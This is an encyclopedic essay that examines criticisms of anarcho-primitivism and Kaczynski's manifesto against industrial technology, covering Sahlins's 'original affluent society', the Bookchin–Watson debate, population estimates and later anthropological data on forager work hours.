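# Criticism of anarcho-primitivism and of Kaczynski's case against technology

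## What anarcho-primitivists and Kaczynski claimed, 1966 to 1995

Anarcho-primitivists are anarchists who hold that civilization is the root of domination and that people should return to hunting and gathering. Their movement took shape in the United States from the late 1970s, mainly around the Detroit magazine *Fifth Estate* and the writer John Zerzan. Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor whom newspapers called the Unabomber, held a related but different position. He argued that industrial technology destroys human freedom, that reform cannot prevent this, and that a revolution must bring industrial society down. Other anarchists, anthropologists and philosophers have criticized one or both positions since the 1990s, and the dispute has lately extended to the dangers of artificial intelligence. Critics tend to treat the two positions as one because both oppose modern technology,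 but they start from different premises. The older premise concerns how many hours a week it takes to live on wild food.

### Sahlins and the 15-hour week

In April 1966, the anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore organized a conference at the University of Chicago on hunter-gatherers (foragers), people who live mainly on wild plants and animals. They published the proceedings as *Man the Hunter* (1968). At the conference, their colleague Marshall Sahlins used Lee's field data to present his idea of the "original affluent society". He refined it in his 1972 book *Stone Age Economics*, as Jacqueline Solway recounts in *The Politics of Egalitarianism*.

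Textbooks of the time described foragers as people who worked without rest on the edge of starvation. In *The Original Affluent Society*, the first chapter of that book, Sahlins responded by defining an affluent society as one in which people easily satisfy all their material wants. They can do this by producing much, as industrial societies do, or by desiring little, which Sahlins called the "Zen road to affluence". He treated scarcity as a relation between means and ends, and a bow and arrow may be adequate to a hunter's ends. Nomads also have a practical reason to want little, since they must carry whatever they own. Sahlins thought foragers had never made an institution of acquisitiveness, not that they were suppressing a natural greed.

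Sahlins took his best-known number from Lee's work among the Dobe Bushmen, a group of !Kung San in Botswana. Lee recorded how a dry-season camp of 41 people got its food over four weeks in July and August 1964. About 65 percent of them produced food, and each of these workers spent roughly two and a half days a week on it. With a six-hour working day, that is about 15 hours a week, or 2 hours 9 minutes a day. The Dobe got 2,140 calories per person per day, while Lee estimated that they needed 1,975, and millions of edible nuts in the district rotted on the ground unpicked. Sahlins pointed out that the figure for working time leaves out cooking and making implements. Lee estimated that cooking, cracking nuts and fetching wood and water took one to three hours of each day that a woman spent at home.

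Sahlins cited similar findings for other groups. Members of a 1948 expedition found that people at two Aboriginal camps in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. Their records covered only 14 days at one camp and seven at the other, and Sahlins advised "serious reservations" about generalizing from them alone. He also cited a rough estimate that the Hadza of East Africa spent under two hours a day obtaining food. The Hadza were surrounded by farmers but had declined to take up farming, mainly because they thought it would be too much work. Sahlins also argued that such peoples were a hard test of the thesis, because farmers and industrial states had pushed them off the better land.

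In a passage that *Fifth Estate* kept in its 2005 edition of *The Original Affluent Society*, Sahlins concluded that foragers average three to five hours per adult worker per day in food production, and that people probably had to work harder once they began to farm. He added that hunger has grown with the evolution of culture, both relatively and absolutely, though he allowed that some hunters go through hard times. As he stated it, this thesis of primitive affluence concerns work, wants and hunger, and contains no theory of the state and no political program.

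### From affluence to a case against civilization

*Fifth Estate* supplied both the theory and some of the politics. David Watson, who often wrote as George Bradford, became its best-known writer on the subject, and his *Introduction to the Origins of Primitivism Set* (2010) opens a collection of the magazine's early essays. The first is a 1977 review of the poet Gary Snyder by Peter Werbe, another of the magazine's writers. Werbe applied the 15-hour week to the people of the Upper Paleolithic in general, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and blamed civilization for human misery. He also borrowed the argument that the state lasted because people who depended wholly on crops and had forgotten how to forage could no longer escape slavery by fleeing into the wilderness.

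The magazine printed an adaptation of *The Original Affluent Society* in June 1979, with an introduction by Werbe. He argued that farming tied people to one place, produced a surplus that rulers could take, and made people easy to subject to an ideology of obedience. He treated technology as central to this history and held that technical development, oppression and slaughter had risen together.

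Watson extended the argument to modern machinery. In his 1980 introduction to a speech by the Lakota activist Russell Means, he rejected both technology ("modern, industrial, at least") and the belief in historical progress that liberals and Marxists share. Four years later, a reader cited the dictionary to object that "technology" means machines, not a system of domination. Bradford (1984), in *A System of Domination—Technology*, replied that this common view of technology as a neutral tool hides the problem. According to Steve Millett's scholarly study *Technology is capital* (2004), the magazine's central claim is that capitalism's technologies are inseparable from the economic and social system around them.

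These writers were less clear about what they wanted in its place than the name primitivism suggests. Werbe wrote in 1979 that he was not proposing the Stone Age as a model or a return to foraging as a livelihood. He cited the Stone Age as proof that people had not always lived with alarm clocks and factories. Watson hoped in 1980 for a new culture that would draw on both the remotest past and utopian possibilities, and in 2010 he wrote of tribal societies that "there is no way they can be fully reproduced".

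Zerzan went much further. In 1983 he published an essay in *Fifth Estate* that treated time itself as part of the problem. In his reply, which appears in *Fifth Estate*'s *John Zerzan* archive, Watson affirmed their "mutual desire to abolish technological civilization, capital and domination" but disagreed with him about time. One section of the reply is headed "Myth of an Original No-time in Primitive Societies".

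Zerzan's fullest statement is *Future Primitive*, which first ran in the magazine *Anarchy: A Journal of Desire Armed* and became the title essay of a book in 1994. Zerzan credited Lee and Sahlins with overturning the old picture of prehistory and described life before farming as one of "leisure, intimacy with nature, sensual wisdom, sexual equality, and health". He expected the reply that early humans lived simply because they lacked the intelligence to do anything else, so he cited archaeologists who had worked out what it takes to make an Acheulean hand axe, a teardrop-shaped stone tool that people made for about a million years. The maker has to plan a sequence of blows and picture the finished form in three dimensions, which two of these archaeologists took as a sign of intelligence like that of modern adults. Yet stone tools hardly changed in more than two million years. Zerzan concluded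 that people could have specialized, made symbols and planted crops but refused to until very recently.

Zerzan attributed the end of this refusal to the division of labor, which he thought developed too slowly for anyone to notice and opened small rifts in communities that had been whole. In his account, symbolic culture, by which he meant reckoned time, language, number, ritual and art, arose to conceal these rifts. Ritual held together groups that no longer cohered by themselves, and shamans who claimed sole access to the spirits gained power over everyone else. Zerzan thought that every symbolic form carries a will to control. People who had first domesticated themselves through language, ritual and art went on to domesticate plants and animals about 10,000 years ago. He held that farming led to "priests, kings, drudgery, sexual inequality, warfare", along with smaller bodies, tooth decay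 and most infectious diseases. He admitted that, given these results, it remained bewildering that anyone took up farming.

For evidence of what came before, Zerzan relied heavily on living foragers such as the Mbuti of central Africa, who have no chiefs and decide by consensus. He acknowledged that contact with outsiders had influenced all such groups. Near the beginning of the essay, he wrote hopefully of learning from prehistory what "we might again become".

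### Kaczynski's argument

Between 1978 and 1995, Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with bombs he mailed or planted. In paragraph 96 of *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), he wrote that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression on the public.

Kaczynski wrote the manifesto alone, though it uses "we" and *The Washington Post* printed it in September 1995 under the pseudonym FC, for Freedom Club. Its 232 numbered paragraphs begin from psychology and contain little about prehistory. In paragraph 33 Kaczynski posited a human need, "probably based in biology", that he called the power process. He argued that people must have goals that take effort and must reach at least some of them, and that most people also need autonomy, which means that they direct the effort themselves. In his view, a man who could have anything by wishing for it would end up bored and perhaps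 depressed (paragraph 34), and a person who keeps failing at important goals ends up defeated. People can have autonomy while working in a small group. If half a dozen people settle on a goal and reach it together, they have all met the need for the power process, while people who carry out rigid orders have not (paragraph 42).

In paragraphs 59 to 67, Kaczynski divided human drives into those that people can satisfy with minimal effort, those that take serious effort, and those that no effort can satisfy. He argued that only the second kind serves the power process. In primitive societies, food and shelter took serious effort. Industrial society has made them nearly effortless, he argued, because holding a job mostly takes obedience. It has also put security out of reach, since an individual can do nothing about the safety standards of a nuclear plant or the pesticide in food. The drives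 that still take serious effort are largely artificial, such as the wants that advertisers create.

The other substitute is what he called a surrogate activity, the pursuit of a goal that people set up merely to have something to work toward. The test in paragraph 39 supposes that a person has to spend most of his time and energy on his biological needs, in work that uses his mind and body in varied and interesting ways. If he would not feel seriously deprived without the goal, pursuing it is a surrogate activity. Kaczynski was sure that Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who studied marine biology, would not have missed it if he had had to work for his living in this way. He considered love and sex real goals, but science, sport, art, humanitarian work and the corporate career in large part surrogates. For many people these never quite satisfy, so the long-distance runner always has to run farther.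 Kaczynski wrote in paragraph 86 that even if most people were content, he would still oppose industrial society, because he found it demeaning to meet the need through surrogates.

Kaczynski defined freedom in paragraph 94 as the opportunity to go through the power process with real goals and without interference from anyone, especially large organizations, however kindly they behave. It means control, alone or in a small group, over one's food, clothing, shelter and defense. Nobody in an industrial society can have this freedom, he argued, because industrial production needs the cooperation of huge numbers of people. When a decision affects a million people, each of them has, on average, a one-millionth share in making it (paragraph 117). Kaczynski blamed technology for this rather than capitalism or socialism, because technical necessity drives both, he wrote in paragraph 119.

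Kaczynski also thought that people could not keep the good parts of technology without the bad. His example, in paragraphs 121 to 124, was medicine. Its progress depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment, so anyone who wants modern medicine has to keep the rest. He argued that medical progress would cause trouble even by itself. If doctors cured diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to it would have as many surviving children as anyone else, the genes would spread, and society would turn to eugenics or genetic engineering. A code of medical ethics would not protect people, he argued, because whoever wrote it would be imposing their values on everyone else's genes.

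Kaczynski's general argument against reform, in paragraphs 99 to 111, rests on rules of thumb about history. He argued that a small change to a long-term trend soon fades, while a change large enough to last alters the whole society in ways nobody can predict. For the same reason, he thought, nobody can design a new society on paper. He saw the growth of technology at freedom's expense as such a trend, so he expected mild reforms to fade and reformers to retreat from strong ones as soon as the disruption showed.

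The specific part of Kaczynski's argument explains why technology keeps eroding freedom. Paragraph 125 compares technology to a powerful neighbor who demands a piece of a weaker man's land, settles for half of what he asked, and later comes back for more. Paragraph 127 gives the car as an example. At first, owning one was optional, and walkers lost nothing. Then cities spread out around the car until most people could no longer walk to work or the shops, and the car became a necessity. Kaczynski argues that each invention looks harmless when it arrives, but people come to depend on it and cannot go back. Laws that protect freedom, by contrast, lapse when reformers tire or politics shifts (paragraphs 128 to 133).

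Kaczynski therefore called for revolution, by which he meant overthrowing an economic and technological order, not a government. He left open whether it would involve violence. He thought revolution was easier than reform in one respect, because people will make sacrifices for a vision of a new world that they will not make to restrain genetic engineering (paragraph 141). In the meantime, he wanted revolutionaries to heighten the stresses within industrial society and spread an ideology hostile to technology, with wild nature as its positive ideal. After a breakdown, they should destroy the factories and burn the technical books so that nobody could rebuild the system (paragraph 166). He conceded that a sudden collapse would kill many people, since the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology (paragraph 167). He answered that the system would collapse more disastrously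 later if it kept growing, and that freedom and dignity may matter more than a long life. He also warned, in a few paragraphs on intelligent machines, that people might drift into depending on them.

Some technology would survive the revolution. In paragraph 208 Kaczynski distinguished small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from technology that depends on large organizations. When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels and smiths could still make steel, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and nobody rebuilt them. A refrigerator also depends on large organizations, because it needs factory-made parts and a steady supply of electricity. He expected that if industrial technology were lost for a generation or so, rebuilding it would take centuries. He proposed no design for the society that would follow, but he wrote that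 people would live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters, because without advanced technology there is no other way to live (paragraph 184).

### Two different targets

Zerzan blamed the division of labor and the symbols that came with it, both of which he placed before farming. The *Fifth Estate* writers blamed civilization from the first farmers onward, with technology and capital at its core. Kaczynski granted in paragraph 58 that most civilized societies have probably interfered with the power process, but he held that the problem became acute with industry, which he wanted to destroy.

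Zerzan and Kaczynski also wanted different kinds of society. Zerzan admired foragers for their equality, their leisure and their freedom from rulers. Kaczynski would have accepted villages with plows and forges, and he refused to make social justice a second goal because enforcing it would require central organization and the technology to run it (paragraph 201). He also valued the opposite of the leisure Zerzan admired. He thought hunters were well off because getting food took effort, whereas Sahlins thought they were well off because food came easily. Kaczynski later directly attacked the primitivists' picture of foraging life.

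In a 1996 passage that Millett quotes, Watson wrote that his outlook offered "no qualitatively special insight into how to transform or dismantle mass society". Kaczynski, by contrast, had a strategy, which called for a small, committed minority, a worldwide attack and a single aim. He called himself an anarchist, but added in a note that nonviolent anarchists would probably disown him. Evidence that foragers worked long hours or beat their wives therefore weakens Zerzan's case far more than Kaczynski's, and an objection to bombs, or to a deliberate collapse, does not by itself answer a writer who proposed neither.

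## Bookchin's attack of 1995 and the objection from population

In June 1995, three months before *The Washington Post* printed Kaczynski's manifesto, Murray Bookchin's *Social Anarchism or Lifestyle Anarchism* accused a number of fellow anarchists of giving up on revolution. Bookchin had introduced many American radicals to anarchism and ecology in the 1960s, and he called his own position social anarchism. Social anarchists want an organized movement to replace the state with a confederation of self-governing towns, whose citizens decide by direct vote and hold wealth in common. He called the opposing camp lifestyle anarchism, which covered individualists, mystics and primitivists. Among the primitivists, he singled out Zerzan and Watson. He attacked their picture of prehistory at length, but his main complaint was political.

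### Machines or their owners

Watson had written in 1990 that "mass technics", meaning large-scale industrial technology, had outgrown the societies that produced it and become independent of them. Bookchin thought this reversed cause and effect. When a company installs automatic machinery and lays off workers, he argued, the owners do the damage, because they use the machine to replace people or to work them harder. A rational society could use the same machine to free people from drudgery. He compared the mistake to one Marx described in *Capital*, in which the wage contract looks like an equal exchange and so hides the profit that the employer draws from the worker. Bookchin argued that the phrase "industrial society" likewise hides the market competition that drives owners to expand, so people who adopt the phrase fight machines instead of capitalism.

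Bookchin drew his evidence from North American history. Before railroads reached most of the continent, settlers used axes, black-powder muskets, horse-drawn wagons and moldboard plows to clear huge areas of forest, wear out the soil of entire regions and nearly wipe out the native peoples. Land speculators carved up much of the Ohio River valley with the same tools. He added that Southern planters wanted slaves in large part because no machine could yet plant and pick cotton.

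Bookchin's example shows that people could devastate a continent without steam engines, which counts against anyone who dates ecological ruin from the factory. It doesn't count against primitivists, because they blame farming, and plows are farmers' tools. It also does little against Kaczynski, who did blame industry, because his main complaint was the loss of freedom. Bookchin later weakened his own claim that capitalism was to blame. In 1998 he pointed out that people had felled the forests of Yorkshire for charcoal before capitalism developed in Britain, and that medieval Europeans had deforested much of their continent with nearly Neolithic tools. If so, such destruction does not require capitalism either.

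Bookchin also granted that many technologies are "inherently domineering and ecologically dangerous". In his view, nuclear power, very large dams, weapons manufacture and even the factory system had done harm almost from the start. This is hard to square with his claim that capitalist relations determine how people use technology, because a reactor that is domineering by nature remains so when a town assembly owns it. The concession is also broad, since factories make most of the goods in an industrial economy. Bookchin could still hold that competition explains why companies build so many reactors, and that people should keep the machines that do no such harm. But he could no longer treat criticism of technology as a mere distraction from capitalism, since he and a moderate critic would now differ over which machines to keep.

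His remaining charge was that primitivism gives people nothing to do together. He wrote that it allows "no room for social institutions, political organizations, and radical programs", and he thought the owners of capital had nothing to fear from it. He also mocked *Fifth Estate* for buying a computer and announcing that it hated the machine. That is embarrassing for the magazine but has no bearing on whether its writers were right about computers. The charge about programs is more serious, and Watson conceded much of it a year later when he wrote that his outlook offered no special insight into how to dismantle mass society.

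### The replies and Bookchin's rejoinder

Watson answered with a book, *Beyond Bookchin*. *Fifth Estate* published parts of it as *Beyond Bookchin (excerpts)* (Watson and Welzer, 1996), with an introduction by Steve Welzer, a Green newsletter editor. Watson first objected that it was absurd to group him with Zerzan, with whom he had argued for years. He then quoted Bookchin's claim that anyone who advises us to reduce our technology significantly is advising us, "in all logic", to return to the Stone Age. Watson replied that even a drastic reduction of late twentieth-century technology need not end with the digging stick and the bow. He wrote that people have a duty to make rational and ethical choices about technology, and that only a "tiny number of feckless souls" believe in a literal return to the Stone Age.

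Bookchin (1998), in *Whither Anarchism?*, tried to work out what those choices would leave. In Watson's older articles he found calls to end road repair and giant hospitals, replace cities with farms and forests, and "pull the plug on the communications system". Watson had also rejected solar, wind and water technologies as products of a hierarchical division of labor. Bookchin concluded that people would have little left but their own muscles and would probably live at about the economic level of twelfth-century Europe, which had serfs, barons and famines without any modern machinery. He was treating calls to action as a detailed plan, and some of his inferences are jokes, such as his worry about the potter's wheel. But Watson had named many technologies he opposed and hardly any he would keep, so readers could not tell how far back he wanted to go.

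The two men also disagreed about causes. In the *Fifth Estate* excerpts, Watson cited Bookchin's own remark that even the sturdiest oil tankers drift off course and sink. He argued that greed therefore cannot fully explain oil spills, because a society that ships oil around the world will have spills whoever owns the ships. He wanted a wider definition of capitalism that included mass technology, the growing state and the belief in progress, and treated none of them as the first cause. Bookchin answered that so wide a definition no longer identifies anything specific. All the species in a forest affect one another, he wrote, but the most common trees shape it far more than the ferns beneath them. He then quoted a string of passages in which technology governs people and their social arrangements, to show that Watson did have a first cause. The quotations damage Watson's claim to have none,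 but Bookchin never explained how common ownership would prevent spills in a shipping system prone to accidents.

Bookchin and Watson both claimed the support of Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology from whom Watson took the idea of the "megamachine", a whole society organized as one machine. In 1995 Bookchin quoted *Technics and Civilization*, from the early 1930s, in which Mumford praised machines for teaching cooperation and dispelling superstition, and called a return to the primitive a "neurotic adaptation". Watson replied that nobody had called Mumford an enemy of machines, and that Mumford had come to regret his early hopes. By 1970, in *The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford was defending the moral culture of Neolithic villages. Bookchin cited the same book, in which Mumford also condemned the "attack against civilization itself" and described the potential benefits of modern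 technology, under more humane direction, as immense. These passages are compatible, because Mumford lost much of his faith in technical progress but never wanted to abandon civilization. His work therefore does not support Zerzan's position, but it supports Watson's more than Bookchin acknowledged.

Two of Bookchin's points in 1998 addressed the weakest parts of Watson's position. Watson thought it "ludicrous" that citizen assemblies could make informed decisions about chemical engineering or communications grids, because they would end up deferring to experts. Bookchin replied that legislators without technical training already make such decisions, and that it would be authoritarian to deny electricity or medicine to poor countries that want them. Watson had also written that it "remains unclear to us today" how kings and classes arose. Bookchin argued that nobody would then know how to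 stop them from arising again after a return to simpler life. Zerzan attributed domination to the slow growth of the division of labor, but he thought people had not noticed it happening, so he faces the same difficulty.

Bob Black, an American anarchist known for his essays against work, replied to Bookchin in *Anarchy after Leftism* (1997). Black argued that a town assembly whose majority binds everyone else is a small state, and that Bookchin was therefore the one who had left anarchism. He also defended primitive affluence and denied that labor-saving machines had saved much labor. Bookchin considered the book malicious and refused to answer it, except to correct Black's running joke that he was a college dean by noting that he had cut his ties with the college in 1981. He had already defended majority rule in 1995, when he recalled how a minority had manipulated the consensus procedure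 of the Clamshell Alliance, an antinuclear group of the 1970s, and destroyed the movement. That argument criticizes consensus but does not answer Black's objection that a binding vote leaves the outvoted unfree.

### How many people each way of life could feed

Bookchin touched on population only in passing, when he accused Watson of coming close to Malthus and credited machines with refuting the idea that population must outgrow the food supply. Yet his twelfth-century comparison bears directly on the subject, because the world then held fewer than half a billion people. Anarchist critics in the next decade made population their main objection. In the pamphlet *Anarchism vs. Primitivism* (2003), Sheppard warned that the primitivist agenda would strip people of medical care, shelter, food supplies and the networks that distribute them. He ended by predicting "the deaths of billions if its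 precepts were followed". Noam Chomsky, in an interview collected in *Chomsky on Anarchism* (2005), thought that primitivists did not realize they were calling for the deaths of millions, since city dwellers cannot live without the structures that supply them.

In *Civilisation, Primitivism and Anarchism*, the Irish anarchist Andrew Flood (2004) gave figures for the population objection. A pine tree may capture sunlight as well as a lettuce does, but people can eat most of the lettuce and none of the pine. Over some 12,000 years, farmers have bred crops that put more of their energy into the edible parts, and have planted them close together. An acre of organic potatoes can yield 15,000 pounds of food, while an acre of Irish oak forest provides acorns, berries, wild garlic and an occasional deer. Flood gave a typical forager density of one person per 10 square kilometers. He used 100 million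 as the maximum number of foragers the planet could support, when the world population was about 6 billion.

Flood took these figures from web pages, in one case from a cached copy, so they need checking. The estimate of 100 million looks generous, since the same method gave a maximum of 30 billion for farming. The world has roughly 105 million square kilometers of habitable land, excluding ice and barren ground. At Flood's typical density, that land would support about 10 million foragers, which is also the highest estimate he cited for the population before farming. Foragers on rich coasts, however, lived far closer together than those in deserts, and Sahlins's point that farmers had pushed recent foragers off the better land suggests that modern densities are too low a guide. The objection from population still holds, because feeding the 8.3 billion people alive today by foraging would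 require the land to support about 80 people per square kilometer, nearly 800 times Flood's typical density.

Giving up less technology would still leave a large shortfall. Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb. Before the twentieth century, farmers got it mainly from manure and plants such as beans and clover. Factories now make it from air and natural gas by the Haber-Bosch process. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008) that this fertilizer fed 48 percent of humanity. If that share still holds, farming without it would feed about 4.3 billion people. It could feed more if people ate less meat and wasted less food, so this estimate is the most adjustable of the cases.

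A return to the farming of 1800 would remove tractors, pesticides and modern crop varieties as well. About a billion people were alive then, which is not necessarily the most that such farming could feed. Farmers who kept today's knowledge of soils and germs might feed more. But the farmers of 1800 also had canals, ocean shipping and large markets.

| How people get food | People it could support | Share of today's 8.3 billion |
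|---|---|---|
| Modern farming without synthetic nitrogen | about 4.3 billion | 52% |
| Farming as in 1800 | about 1 billion | 12% |
| Foraging, at Flood's ceiling | 100 million | 1.2% |
| Foraging, at Flood's typical density | about 10 million | 0.1% |

Kaczynski proposed a world of peasants, herdsmen and village smiths. It could support about as many people as farming did in 1800, or somewhat fewer, because the shipping and markets of 1800 depended on large organizations that he wanted gone. Zerzan wanted to undo the domestication of plants and animals, so his world could support only as many people as foraging can. On these figures, Kaczynski's world could support at least ten times as many people as Zerzan's, and about one in eight of those now alive.

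### Gradual decline or collapse

Some primitivists called the objection a slur. John Moore, a British primitivist whom Flood quoted, wrote that people who reject the state and its armies could never organize a slaughter, but people can starve without anyone organizing it. Flood also found others in the movement who accepted mass death as a consequence. A group called the Coalition Against Civilisation wrote that "a lot of people would die upon civil collapse", and the writer Derrick Jensen wanted civilization brought down "now".

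An anonymous respondent, whose comment appears with Flood's essay, denied that opposing civilization means giving up farming, and thought the planet could sustain about one billion people in agricultural societies. He added that the population could fall gradually, since people die every day. This position is consistent, but it gives up foraging and leaves people living much like Kaczynski's peasants and herdsmen. Zerzan replied that population is more an effect of domestication than a cause of it, so numbers "might come down fairly quickly" as people moved away from domestication. He wrote that he knew nobody who said this could happen overnight. Another respondent, who signed himself Aragorn!, found it bizarre to ask an anarchist for a realistic alternative.

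Flood (2005), in *Is primitivism realistic?*, answered that Zerzan had the order wrong. If people stopped growing crops while billions still depended on them, the population would indeed fall quickly, because people would starve within months. For the decline to be peaceful, farms and fertilizer plants would have to keep running until the population had shrunk. Flood also doubted that anyone could persuade the world to have so few children, noting that even China's compulsory one-child policy had not reduced its population.

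Events have contradicted him on that last point. China's population began to fall in 2022, after the government had dropped its one-child policy, and South Korean women have averaged fewer than one child each since 2018 without any compulsion. A long voluntary decline is therefore possible. If women everywhere averaged one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. With 30 years to a generation, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to 1 billion in about 90 years, to 100 million in about 190, and to 10 million in about 290, plus some decades while older people lived out their lives. The worldwide average would have to stay at one child throughout. Flood noted that religious or other minorities might choose large families, and over two centuries their descendants would make up a growing share of the population.

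Such a decline need not kill anyone, so Sheppard's charge of atrocity does not apply to a primitivist who would wait for it. But that primitivist cannot also claim that time is short, because even if nobody had another child from today, most people now under 40 would still be alive in 30 years. Flood points out that Zerzan made this claim when he told Jensen in an interview that "in a few decades there won't be much left to fight for".

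Primitivists who expect a crash anyway can say that they are only predicting it. Flood argued that a crash would not give them what they want. The rich would keep the remaining fuel, and the first to die would be the poor of cities such as Cairo, who depend on imported food and on the intensively farmed Nile valley. The anonymous respondent thought that the poor would revolt once the elite had nothing left to offer them. Even if they did, a revolt would not produce food. Flood also argued that survivors would remember how to smelt iron and purify water, and would start building again. Kaczynski had foreseen this problem, which is why he wanted the technical books burned.

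*Why I am not an Anti-Primitivist* (Jarach, 2010) extends the question to all anarchists, with a section heading about whether any of them can feed six billion people. The question is fair to put to Flood and Bookchin, who need to explain how free federations would run fertilizer plants and grain shipping without a state. But they propose to keep the plants, and if they failed to run them, the resulting hunger would not have been part of their plan.

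Kaczynski thought that slow reforms fade and that the system must break before technology makes a break impossible. His position therefore rules out a peaceful decline to one billion people, which would take a century. A sudden break would probably also leave fewer survivors than the farming of 1800 could feed. Most people now live in cities and have never farmed, and there are not enough draft animals, hand tools or suitable seed to put billions of them to work on the land within a season.

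## How hunter-gatherers lived: the evidence on primitive affluence

Zerzan held that foragers had leisure, health and equality, though foraging could feed only a small fraction of the people now alive. The best-known evidence for the leisure was the 15-hour work week that Sahlins took from Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung. Lee later counted their work more fully, and his total was nearly three times as high.

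### What Lee counted as work

Lee wanted to compare the !Kung's working hours with an office worker's week, so he recorded when each person left the Dobe camp and when they came back. In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, a review of the research on Sahlins's thesis, David Kaplan (2000) pointed out that the survey missed chores in camp and ended on August 1, at the start of the three months when water and food are scarcest. Lee had written in his dissertation that during those months the !Kung had to use "increasingly arduous tactics" to keep up a good diet.

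Lee later added toolmaking and housework to the count. Bob Black, a critic of Bookchin, gave the daily figures in *Primitive Affluence* (1992). Men spent 64 minutes a day on toolmaking and 2.2 hours on housework, mostly cracking nuts and cooking. Women spent 45 minutes on toolmaking and 3.2 hours on housework. Subtracting a week of this work from Lee's weekly totals leaves the time spent getting food.

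| Hours per week | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 21.6 | 12.5 |
| Making and repairing tools | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Housework | 15.4 | 22.4 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 |

The figure of 15 hours is close to the average time men and women spent searching for food, about 17 hours, but it falls far short of all the work they had to do. Even the full count leaves out childcare, so the women's total is probably too low.

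Black accepted the new totals and argued that they made the !Kung look better, because a fair comparison must also add housework to the modern working week. He cited a finding that in 1977 American wives with jobs did 35 hours of housework a week on top of their paid work, about 75 hours in total. Black was right to count housework for both societies, but he used the hardest-worked group in modern society to represent it and gave no total for modern men.

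### Work with and without markets

A better comparison would use one definition of work for many societies. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) came close to this, using 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small societies in Africa, South America and Indonesia. Between 1972 and 1987, anthropologists had visited randomly chosen adults at random times of day and noted what each was doing. If a woman was cooking in a tenth of the observations, she spent about a tenth of her daytime hours cooking. Bhui and colleagues counted housework and childcare as work, along with hunting, farming and paid labor. They then asked whether people worked longer when more of their work was commercial, meaning done for wages or for sale.

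Men who did no commercial work worked about 45 hours a week, and men whose work was entirely commercial worked 10 to 15 hours more, depending on whether schooling and other learning counted as commercial. When Bhui and colleagues added national surveys from 14 industrialized countries, the gap was 10 to 11 hours, which puts the week of men in entirely commercial work at about 55 hours. Women worked nearly 55 hours whether their work was commercial or not. Nobody recorded activities at night, but the anthropologists reported that people did little work then. Bhui and colleagues calculated that unrecorded night work could not account for the whole gap among men.

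This partly supports Sahlins. He argued that markets teach people to want more and so to work more. The men's hours fit that argument, although the data cannot show that new wants were the cause. The Efe of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who came closest to full-time foraging, worked the second least of all the groups. But even the least commercial people generally worked far longer than Sahlins claimed, and women without markets had no more free time than women with them. The men without markets may also have had more tiring work, since they seem to have used at least as much energy as anyone else.

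Black's comparison holds up in a milder form. If people in commercial societies work about 55 hours a week, the !Kung men worked about ten hours less. The gap for !Kung women looks larger, but Lee left out childcare, which Bhui and colleagues counted.

The study is weaker evidence on Zerzan's claim that farming brought drudgery, because seven of the eight societies already grew crops or kept herds. Bhui and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019), who found that Agta foragers in the Philippines who did more farm work had less leisure. Black, however, noted that the Hanunoo, who clear and plant forest plots in the same country, needed only 500 to 1,000 hours of subsistence work a year to support one adult. He thought that work grew heavy when peasants had to pay rents and taxes, which came with states and not with the first gardens. His Hanunoo figure, like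 Lee's first one, leaves out housework. But if he was right about peasants, Zerzan blamed farming for drudgery that rulers imposed thousands of years later.

### Rest, hunger and wants

Sahlins inferred from foragers' short working hours that they wanted little. Kaplan collected cases in which people rested for other reasons. In 1974, high winds destroyed most of the mongongo nuts in one !Kung area and heavy rain scattered the game. By August people had stopped working, saying there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. The G/wi, another Kalahari people, spent the hours from about ten to four in the shade because the heat could kill them. Some !Kung also limited their work because relatives would demand a share of anything extra they brought home.

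Nuts left on the ground do not prove that people had enough to eat. The anthropologist Melvin Konner, who lived among the !Kung, described a woman who has eaten little but nuts for a week and declines to walk another ten miles in the heat, carrying a child, to fetch more. She may go hungry that day. Konner thought she had weighed the effort of the trip against the food, and making that choice does not mean she was affluent.

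Sahlins's kind of affluence depends on people stopping when they have enough, so evidence that better hunters hunt longer is a serious problem for him. Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985), in *How Much Is Enough?*, found this pattern among the Aché of Paraguay, who lived at a mission settlement but still went on foraging trips of several weeks. The 27 men they followed hunted for an average of 6.9 hours on days without rain. If they had wanted only a fixed amount of meat, those who got more per hour should have stopped sooner. Instead they hunted longer, with a correlation of 0.64, although people on these trips were already eating about 3,600 calories a day. The researchers' explanation was that a man can use surplus meat to attract mates and win allies. They found that data from other groups, with one exception, also conflicted with the idea that hunters have limited needs.

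The !Kung, whom he made famous, were also less well fed than he thought. Nancy Howell, a demographer who spent two years with them, reported that they were very thin and often complained of hunger at all times of the year. She thought hunger contributed to many deaths from infection, though few people starved. Lee objected that critics were applying Western standards of height and weight. But he conceded that poor nutrition in childhood might help explain why the !Kung were small, and observed that those raised on milk and grain at cattle posts were significantly taller.

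Kaplan collected evidence against the thesis but acknowledged that several specialists still defended much of it. One of them, Elizabeth Cashdan, wrote in 1989 that later research had shown "affluent" to be an overstatement, but that many foragers did have abundant leisure and excellent nutrition. The claim about leisure has held up better than the claim about food, at least for the !Kung.

### Kaczynski against the primitivists

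Kaczynski read some of the same research in prison, and in *The Truth About Primitive Life* (2008) he accused anarcho-primitivists of replacing the myth of progress with a myth of Eden. He used the Siriono of Bolivia as his example of hard work. According to the anthropologist Allan Holmberg, Siriono men hunted every other day, from daybreak until late afternoon. Kaczynski counted this as 11 hours a day for three and a half days, or about 38 hours of hunting a week. Holmberg had also estimated that the Siriono spent half their waking time hunting and foraging, which comes to about 56 hours a week. Kaczynski concluded that, with other chores, they must have worked far more than 60 hours a week.

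That total is much weaker evidence than Lee's. Holmberg estimated the half rather than timing it, the two methods give totals 18 hours apart, and the Siriono grew some crops. Kaczynski himself reported that they regarded hunting more as a diversion than as work. Still, Kaczynski's example shows that Lee's !Kung can't be taken as typical of all foragers.

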